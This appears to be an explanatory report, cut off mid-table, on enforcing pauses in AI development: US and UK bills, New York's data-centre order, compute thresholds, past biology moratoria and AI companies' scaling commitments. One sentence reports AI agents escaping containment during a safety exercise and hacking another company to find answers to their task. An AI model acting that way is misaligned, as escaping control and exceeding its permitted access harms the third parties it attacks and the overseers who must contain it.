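# Enforcing research moratoria and pauses on AI development

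## What a pause on AI development is and what enforcing it involves

A pause on AI development, or moratorium, is a halt to some part of building AI systems that is due to end on a set date or once some condition is met. A ban, by contrast, has no planned end. The idea of a pause reached a wide public in 2023, when more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, called on AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months". The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The laboratories carried on. By the end of 2026, New York's governor had halted large new data centres in the state, and members of the US Congress and the British Parliament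 had introduced bills that go much further.

Sponsors of these measures give several reasons for them. Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who leads two of the American bills, argues that companies admit they are losing control of their systems. He and his allies also object to rising electricity prices, lost jobs and damage to the environment. What enforcement has to achieve depends on which reason comes first. A town that halts a data centre to protect its water supply has succeeded even if the developer builds in the next county instead. That move would defeat a measure meant to keep anyone from building a system beyond human control.

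### What a pause can stop

Research is the broadest target for a pause, meaning the experiments and mathematics people use to find better ways to build AI. A halt on research applies to universities and people working at home as well as companies. A halt on funding is narrower, since a government or foundation stops paying for the work but it stays legal for anyone with other money. A funding halt would not stop most of the leading work in AI, because private companies pay for it themselves.

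A pause can also target the training run, the computation that produces a model from data. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well on examples. Answering a question with the finished model takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took. A halt on large training runs therefore blocks new and bigger models while people keep using the old ones. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, took this approach in the temporary part of their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems whose training took 10^25 or more operations. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan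 and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

A halt on release lets a developer train and study a model but not offer it to the public. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that once the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill ended, firms would have to submit plans before development and win final approval before public deployment. Approval before release does little about dangers that arise inside a laboratory. For example, Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that during a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment.

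The last target is the data centre, which houses the chips. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) describes a proposal by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, to stop the construction and expansion of data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Existing sites could go on training models, and their operators could replace old chips with faster ones unless the rule counted that as expansion. Such a pause slows the growth of AI only by slowing the growth of computing capacity.

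### Voluntary and binding pauses

A voluntary pause relies on promises or professional norms, and breaking it carries no legal penalty. A binding pause is imposed through a law, a treaty, a permit rule or a funding condition. The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a voluntary pause, and for a binding one if that failed.

Company leaders have mostly made their support for a pause conditional on others pausing too. In statements quoted by Sanders's office, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had also paused, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said a month later that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. All the leaders could be sincere and still no company would stop, because none can see whether its rivals have stopped.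 A binding rule can provide that assurance if breaches are detected and penalised. Casar objects to relying on promises for a different reason. He told reporters that voluntary commitments based on each firm's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". An advantage of a voluntary pause is that a few companies could begin one tomorrow, without legislation.

Binding pauses vary considerably in scope. New York's order blocks large new data centres for up to a year, as ABC News reported in *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), cautions that the order is not a blanket ban, despite what headlines suggest.

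### Chips, operations and megawatts

Most proposals to pause AI turn on computing capacity, or compute, and anyone judging them needs three units.

The first is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of operations in it. The threshold of 10^25 in the Sanders and Casar bill is a one followed by 25 zeros. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers state in operations per second.

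AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple operations at the same time. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, became the common standard for comparing them. It can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the number format usually used for training, though real training runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that because chips are sometimes idle until data arrives or other chips finish. Since data centres mix several generations of chips, analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents, counting a chip with twice the performance of an H100 as two. The conversion is approximate because a newer chip may be twice as fast at one kind of calculation and four times as fast at another, so a regulator who writes this unit into a rule must also specify which kind of calculation to use for the comparison.

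The time a run takes follows from these figures:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

A single H100 would need about 800 years to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand of them would need 29 days, and a hundred thousand would need about three.

Planners and utilities describe the size of a data centre by the electrical power it needs, measured in megawatts. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling. New York's order applies to projects that need more than 50 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 40,000 American homes. That much power would run about 36,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^25 operations in about eight days. A developer could therefore build just under New York's limit and still carry out runs that the Sanders and Casar bill would forbid, so a halt on data centres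 should not be treated as a substitute for a halt on training. Governor Kathy Hochul's order is meant to give officials time to study the effects on the grid, water, air quality and climate goals, not to prevent such runs.

Chips and buildings are easier to regulate than ideas because they are scarce, bulky and hard to acquire in secret. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A large site needs land, building permits, cooling equipment and a grid connection, and the developer has to ask somebody for most of these. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that when New York acted, projects with a combined demand of more than 12,000 megawatts, including data centres, were already seeking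 connections in the state, so the state had a record of much of what it was about to halt. A better training method leaves no such record. Its inventor can explain it in an email or carry it across a border in memory, and even a finished model is only a file. Better methods also weaken limits on hardware, because they let a developer get the same ability from fewer operations.

### The five parts of enforcement

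An enforcer needs a rule clear enough that a company and an inspector looking at the same training run or building site would agree on whether it breaks the rule. The enforcer also needs legal power, which may come from a new statute, an existing one that an agency can apply, or a governor's authority over permits. Courts can strike down a rule that lacks this legal basis. The enforcer then needs a way to detect breaches and a penalty that outweighs what the offender stood to gain. Finally, it needs a way to stop leakage, the movement of the forbidden work to a place that still allows it.

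Sanders and Casar propose a pause with a threshold of 10^25 operations. Its legal power would come from a federal statute and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, which does not exist yet and which nearly all of the proposal depends on. Under the plan in their September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would monitor frontier systems, meaning the most advanced ones, at every stage of their life. Offenders would face prison or the forced dissolution of a company, and the plan would use international agreements and export controls against work abroad.

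In New York, by contrast, Governor Hochul already had authority over state agencies and needed no new statute. Violations are easy to detect when developers must apply before they build, and withholding a permit stops most projects without a fine. But her order applies only within the state, so a developer who is denied a permit there can apply in Pennsylvania.

A weakness in one part of an enforcement system can make the other parts ineffective. The threat of twenty years in prison will not deter an executive who expects never to be caught, and perfect detection at home achieves little if the same company can rent the same chips overseas. To address the overseas problem, the federal data centre bill would ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without equivalent safeguards.

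### The measures in December 2026

None of the three bills in the table has become law. The data centre bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, according to the official text, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). The tracking site Congress Docket lists the last action on that same day, 25 March 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The text of the Sanders and Casar bill, unreleased when they announced it, is now public. The latest movement was in New York, where a separate bill with stringent rules for data centres was on its way to Hochul, Dalban (2026) reported on 3 December in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*. In Britain, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were exploring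 narrower measures.

| Measure | Date | Sponsor | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, US | Senate, 25 March 2026; House, 24 June 2026 | Sanders; Ocasio-Cortez | Introduced in both chambers | U.S. Senate; Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez |
| New York executive order | 14 July 2026 | Hochul | In force | Data Center Watch |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, US | Announced 3 September 2026; introduced 23 September | Sanders; Casar | Introduced; text public | Stan |
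| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, UK | 8 September 2026 | Alex Sobel, Labour MP | Introduced; no government support | Figueiredo |
| Local moratoria, US | More than 100 by March 2026 | Local governments | Enacted | Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders |

Both superintelligence bills have poor prospects. The American bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, though several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. The British bill is a private member's bill, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that these very rarely become law. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the government to back the bill, but the government answered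 that it was not the right approach.

### Whether a pause could work

Supporters think a state can enforce a pause because frontier AI needs scarce chips and large sites. The arithmetic above supports this view for the largest runs. A run of 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, would be hard to hide because it would occupy a million H100s for about a month and draw roughly 1,400 megawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces.

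Critics reply that companies or governments would evade the rule, and their argument is stronger for lower compute thresholds. A thousand H100s could reach 10^25 operations in under ten months on about 1.4 megawatts, as much power as an ordinary industrial building might draw. An evader could also divide the chips among several sites. Whether a pause can be enforced therefore depends heavily on where the threshold is set, and better training methods will keep increasing what a developer can do below any fixed threshold.

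Another objection is that a country that pauses may lose its lead to one that does not, even if everyone at home complies. President Donald Trump describes AI as a race that the United States is winning "over China by a lot" and intends to keep winning. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Successful enforcement at home makes this problem worse, because the more completely one country stops, the more ground it loses. If the American lead is as large as Trump says, a short pause would use up only part of it, but a long one might use up all of it.

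Supporters of the bills want a domestic ban while their governments negotiate an international agreement. *UK ASI Draft Bill*, from ControlAI, the non-profit that drafted the British bill, calls a domestic ban a first step toward such an agreement. Sanders has urged Trump to work with President Xi Jinping of China on limits that include a ban on superintelligence. Others want an agreement without endorsing the domestic ban. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, prefers "a more measured approach" than the Sanders and Casar bill, but has also called for a deal between Trump and Xi that each side could verify and enforce. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has asked for a deal between the two leaders that starts with basic inspections and safety standards.

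## Voluntary research pauses in the life sciences

The signatories of the 2023 open letter on AI asked laboratories to pause some of their work, as biologists had done before. In 1974 eleven molecular biologists asked their colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with genes, and as far as anyone knows they all did. In 2012 influenza researchers paused part of their own work for a year. Geneticists had a looser understanding that nobody should yet make a gene-edited baby, but it failed in 2018, when a scientist in Shenzhen announced that he had made two.

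### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put it into bacteria, which copy it each time they divide. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper by Cook-Deegan for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, reports that Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course in 1971. Robert Pollack, one of the instructors, feared that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists use every day and that also lives in the human gut. He telephoned Berg to talk him out of the experiment, and Berg dropped it.

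By the summer of 1973 other researchers had given *E. coli* a working gene for antibiotic resistance. Scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. His committee published its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second was linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. It asked only for care in a broader group of experiments, which joined animal DNA to bacterial DNA. The committee set no end date, but it asked for an international meeting early the next year and for guidelines from the National Institutes of Health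 (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards that matched the risk. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues set out four levels of safeguards, from laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the lowest to air locks and compulsory showers at the highest. A few experiments remained off limits, including any with genes from the most dangerous pathogens. The seven-month pause ended with the meeting, and on the same day a new NIH committee adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded work.

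The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". Cook-Deegan writes only that no violations are known, which is the safer claim because nobody was inspecting laboratories.

The full guidelines came into force on 23 June 1976 for NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). Other federal agencies soon adopted them. The guidelines were not law, and companies that took no federal money could ignore them, but most chose to comply, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). Members of Congress introduced bills to regulate the research, including some that would have halted all of it until the risks were assessed, but none passed. As the feared hazards failed to appear, NIH loosened the rules in 1978 and twice in 1980. In 1981 it exempted work with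 the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80 per cent of studies used.

#### The San Francisco plasmid

The first known breach came within a year of the guidelines. To copy a mammalian gene in bacteria, researchers needed a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries the gene in, and they could use only plasmids that NIH had certified. In January 1977 the NIH committee approved a better plasmid, called pBR322, but the NIH director still had to certify it. Axel Ullrich's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), was racing a Harvard group and others to copy the gene for insulin. Ullrich heard about the approval through two telephone calls and thought it meant he could use the plasmid.

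Ullrich and his colleagues learned of the mistake on 4 February. They stopped making new copies but kept growing and examining the existing ones until early March. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. In May the university announced the first copy of a mammalian gene. The published paper named a different plasmid, which NIH had certified in April.

The head of the department, William Rutter, had by then telephoned a deputy director of NIH about the breach. He later testified that he meant the call "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". The NIH office that ran the guidelines learned of the breach only in September, when a reporter from *Science* called to ask about it. A Senate hearing followed. UCSF and NIH both investigated, and the result was "no further action".

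A much harsher account came out eighteen years later, because the university had sued the drug company Eli Lilly for infringing its insulin patents and Lilly's lawyers went through the laboratory notebooks. The trial judge, whose findings Cook-Deegan reprints, concluded that the researchers had knowingly kept using the forbidden material, had put data from it into their paper and patent application, and had opened talks with Lilly and the biotechnology company Genentech within days of getting the gene. He ruled the patents unenforceable. *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (Lourie, 1997), the appeals court's decision, reversed that ruling, though the university lost the case on other grounds. UCSF therefore faced no lasting penalty for the breach. The plasmid was safer than the ones the rules allowed, and NIH certified it in July 1977.

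#### Martin Cline

Martin Cline's breach was deliberate. Cline, who headed the blood and cancer division at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood diseases by putting working genes into patients' marrow cells. In May 1979 he applied to the UCLA committee that protects human research subjects. In July 1980, still without a decision, he treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy. The committee turned him down the day after he finished. He had told the Israeli hospital and both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he used it because he thought it was more likely to work.

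Rumours spread among blood researchers that summer. An ethicist at NIH telephoned Cline, who denied everything, and the *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October. The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) reported that UCLA had asked him to step down as division chief while it investigated. The rules covered his work abroad because UCLA had promised the government that its staff would follow them in any country.

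NIH withheld $162,283 from one of Cline's grants and put conditions on the others, according to the Departmental Appeals Board's ruling on his appeal, *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982). He needed advance approval for any new work involving human subjects or recombinant DNA, and the scientists who reviewed his later applications received a report on what he had done. The board upheld all of these measures. Cook-Deegan considers the punishment well chosen because Cline had probably acted to build his reputation, and the penalty mainly damaged it.

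### Bird flu

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual substitute for humans in flu research. That December the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the main conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

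On 20 January 2012, Ron Fouchier, Yoshihiro Kawaoka and 37 other researchers announced a 60-day pause. *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012) lists researchers from most of the leading flu laboratories in North America, Europe and East Asia. They stopped experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, as well as work with the strains that already spread among ferrets (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Flu researchers pause for thought*, 2012). Other research on H5N1 continued.

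The signatories still supported the research but worried about a ban. Two of them, Adolfo García-Sastre and Peter Palese, petitioned the US government on the same day to let the journals publish in full. Kawaoka wrote in *Nature* the following week that it would be "irresponsible" to stop studying how the virus spreads, according to a summary by the health policy organisation KFF. Fouchier acknowledged that he and his colleagues feared a government move against such work, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. "It's a pity that it has come to this," he said.

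Some experts doubted from the first day that 60 days would be enough, as AFP's *Bird flu researchers agree to 60-day halt* (2012) noted, and the signatories later extended the pause so that governments could review laboratory safety. By October, the three lead signatories were arguing in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) that researchers with government and institutional approval should resume work. Governments still disagreed about the laboratory safety level required. Dutch advisers were satisfied with the enhanced level-3 laboratory in Rotterdam, while Canada wanted level 4, the highest, for any such virus that could spread between people.

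The group declared the pause over on 23 January 2013, a year and three days after it began, in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues). They asked scientists not to resume the work in countries that had yet to set their conditions for it, which then still included the United States. Nobody has publicly reported a breach by a signatory, although here too nobody was checking compliance. Both disputed papers had already been published in full in mid-2012. The US government imposed its own funding pause on this kind of work in 2014.

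### Human germline editing

Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so that the resulting person's descendants inherit the change. Governments restricted it long before anyone could do it well. Cook-Deegan found in 1997 that Germany had made it a crime and that Britain's licensing authority had no power to license it. In the United States, the NIH committee merely declined to consider proposals "at present", which left it free to consider them later.

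The gene-editing tool CRISPR, introduced in 2012, made the question of heritable human gene editing urgent. In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington, and its organisers concluded that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with any clinical use until researchers had settled the questions of safety and there was a broad consensus in society that the particular use was appropriate. Laboratory work on embryos could continue as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy. The organisers avoided the word moratorium, set no date, and did not name anyone to judge whether a consensus existed.

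In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had disabled a gene called CCR5, hoping to make the girls resistant to HIV, which their father carried. A third child, from another couple, was born in 2019. Investigators in Guangdong province reported that he had raised the money himself, avoided supervision and relied on a forged ethics approval.

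A 2003 Chinese health ministry rule already forbade He Jiankui's implantation of gene-edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. He left prison in April 2022. Since March 2021, implanting a gene-edited human embryo has been a specific criminal offence in China, with up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases.

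In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on making gene-edited children. One of them was Paul Berg, whose own letter calling for a research pause appeared in 1974. They suggested that governments allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice and debated the matter. Governments never adopted the plan. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and allied bodies called for a ten-year moratorium.

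Companies have since begun to push for embryo editing. In 2025 a Californian start-up called Preventive said that it had raised about $30 million for research on it, from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reports that Origin Genomics, a New York start-up led by Cathy Tie, aims to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Researchers have also edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, and other scientists fear this will encourage people to go further, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* gives the medical argument for embryo editing, that gene-editing treatments already save patients with inherited diseases, but those patients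 can still pass the mutation to their children.

### Why some pauses held

People who study these cases usually offer some mix of five explanations.

| Explanation | Recombinant DNA | Bird flu | Germline editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small community | Yes | Yes | Less and less |
| Control of funding and journals | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Low commercial reward | In 1974, but not by 1977 | Yes | No |
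| Short and defined scope | Defined; seven months | Defined; 60 days became a year | Defined; no end date |
| Regulator ready to take over | Yes | In some countries | Not in China in 2018 |

Nearly every condition favoured the first two pauses, which makes it hard to tell which one made them succeed, so the breaches are more informative.

In a small field, people know who is doing what. Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had paid for both flu studies, expected most of the researchers concerned to sign and remarked that "there aren't a lot of people who are doing that" (TheBlaze, *Scientists put controversial research with deadly lab bred bird flu on hold*, 2012). Gossip also exposed Cline, but only after he had treated both patients. In He's case, several American scientists learned of his plans or of the pregnancy before the announcement, and none of them made it public. A close community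 can catch a breach early only if someone in it is willing to report a colleague.

Control of funding is a better-supported explanation for compliance. NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA work, and even a suspected breach could interrupt a laboratory's funding. When NIH could not find one document for Charles Thomas's laboratory at Harvard, his recombinant DNA grants stopped for five months, until investigators cleared him. He Jiankui had his own money and announced his results in online videos, so no funder or journal editor could stop him. But most companies doing recombinant DNA work in the late 1970s followed the NIH guidelines without taking NIH money, which counts against this explanation. Leading AI companies also pay for their own research and publish on their own websites, so a voluntary pause among them would have to rest on something other than control of funding or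 publication.

Commercial reward explains part of the San Francisco affair. In 1974 recombinant DNA had yielded no products to sell, and the first breach came when insulin was close to becoming one. The trial judge found that commercial interests drove the continued use of the forbidden material. Still, Ullrich's original mistake came from a misunderstanding, and Cline had nothing to sell. Both were racing to be first, and the prospect of scientific fame was enough to motivate them.

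The evidence on length and scope is mixed. The flu pause held for six times longer than planned, so a pause need not be short to work, though a short first term probably made this one easier to sign. The germline norm clearly forbade starting a pregnancy with edited embryos, but He Jiankui did it anyway. The norm was vague about when such work might become acceptable, and he could point to a 2017 report from the US National Academies that accepted such trials in principle under strict conditions. Detailed rules can also cause problems, as the confusion between "approved" and "certified" showed in San Francisco.

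The effect of having a regulator ready to take over from a voluntary pause is hard to assess. NIH took over from the Asilomar meeting the same day, which ended the pause before anyone lost patience with it. Yet every known breach in recombinant DNA research happened after the handover. This is partly because a voluntary pause requires no certificates, so reporters can't ask about missing ones. The stakes had also risen by then, and a regulator's delays can themselves provoke breaches. Cline complained of the delay at UCLA, where the human subjects committee and the biosafety committee had at first each waited for the other, though the appeals board did not accept this as an excuse. In the United States, the germline start-ups now have no regulator to apply to, because since 2015 Congress has used the annual budget to bar the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would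 start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

Fouchier admitted that he was motivated by fear of something worse, which none of the five explanations covers. Scientists had the same fear in the 1970s, when Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, could tell those who disliked his committee that Congress had something worse in mind. Cook-Deegan thinks that if news of the San Francisco breach had come out in the spring of 1977, while Congress was debating, it might have tipped the balance towards a statute. Such a threat gives a profession a reason to keep its members in line, but it does much less to deter one person who expects to keep the fame while the new law burdens his colleagues.

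## Voluntary pauses by AI companies

The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" came out on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and proposed pausing only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the letter, said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other research could go on and people could keep using the systems already on the market. According to The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio*, the signatories included the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta did not sign.

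The six months ended in September without an agreed pause. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter appeared, and he launched it in July. Stability AI released language models in April, though they were far smaller than GPT-4. Anthropic and Meta released new models in July, both weaker than GPT-4 and so within the letter's terms. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so OpenAI may have done what the letter asked for its own reasons. Google probably did not comply, since it announced in May that it was training Gemini, which it launched in December as a rival to GPT-4.

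Outsiders could not have checked whether companies kept to the letter's limit. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or the amount of computing used to train it, so only OpenAI knew exactly where that limit lay. The letter called for a verifiable pause but did not say who would verify it, and no government stepped in.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would have had no good use for the time. That year's models were too weak to deceive anyone or attack computers to any serious degree, and he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The letter did suggest that laboratories and outside experts use the time to write shared safety rules, but the companies later wrote rules separately.

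### Promises to stop if a model is too dangerous

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set safeguards for each level of dangerous ability in a model. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. This commitment did not depend on what anyone else did, unlike the pause in the open letter.

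In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta made a similar promise. Each would set its own threshold for intolerable risk, and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that threshold. The British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, could not penalise a company that broke its promise.

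The policies that four of these companies have published vary in how firmly they commit to stopping.

| Company and version | Trigger for a halt | Who decides | If rivals carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A "highly capable" model without a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its close rivals are safe | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and a trust | No promise to delay |
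| OpenAI, April 2025 | A "Critical" level of ability, until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | May relax its safeguards, if it says so publicly and stays stricter than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A dangerous ability that available safeguards cannot handle; the response "may" include a halt | Internal safety and compliance councils | May not adopt some safeguards |
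| Meta, February 2025 | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, if Meta cannot reduce the risk | Senior managers | A danger that rival models already pose may not count as unique |

OpenAI added its exception for rivals in April 2025. In the same revision, it stopped counting mass persuasion among the dangers that could hold back a model and chose to address it through rules for users instead. Google DeepMind justifies its condition by saying that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer of equally capable models adopts them.

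In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had crossed its highest threshold for cybersecurity, "critical", and that it would soon release the model broadly, with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The release would not necessarily violate OpenAI's 2025 framework, which permits work to continue once safeguards are in place. But OpenAI's own leaders judge whether the safeguards are good enough, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a threshold was handled properly.

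### How Anthropic's promise changed

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but the company had begun to loosen specific requirements. In March it dropped a promise to design the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, calling this needlessly complex. In May it decided that its security at the level it was about to adopt need not withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the greater danger came from large numbers of users bypassing the safeguards.

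Anthropic dropped its main pause commitment in February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the original commitment as a pledge to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive had told *TIME* that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

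An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. That is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means the promise was never much use to a rival trying to predict what Anthropic would do. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, can still propose any change. The board can approve it without any outsider's agreement after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint some of the board's members.

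The current version commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a model it calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

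This leaves out the case where a close rival takes few precautions, which is when a company feels most pressure to hurry. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments do not cover. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If their case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose the danger anyway, the board and the trust must also approve it.

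*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it. Even if a model that clearly qualifies arrives soon, Anthropic's promise to delay may not apply, because it requires clear evidence that no rival is close, and Amodei wrote in September that AI was starting to speed up its own development across the industry.

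### Why each company waits for the others

Early in 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if others did. In July, senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to support a global effort. On 12 September, Amodei published his call for a slower pace, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

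A simple game shows how companies can all hold this view and still carry on. In the game, there are only two companies, A and B, and each must choose whether to pause or carry on without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to A, and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | B pauses | B continues |
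|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

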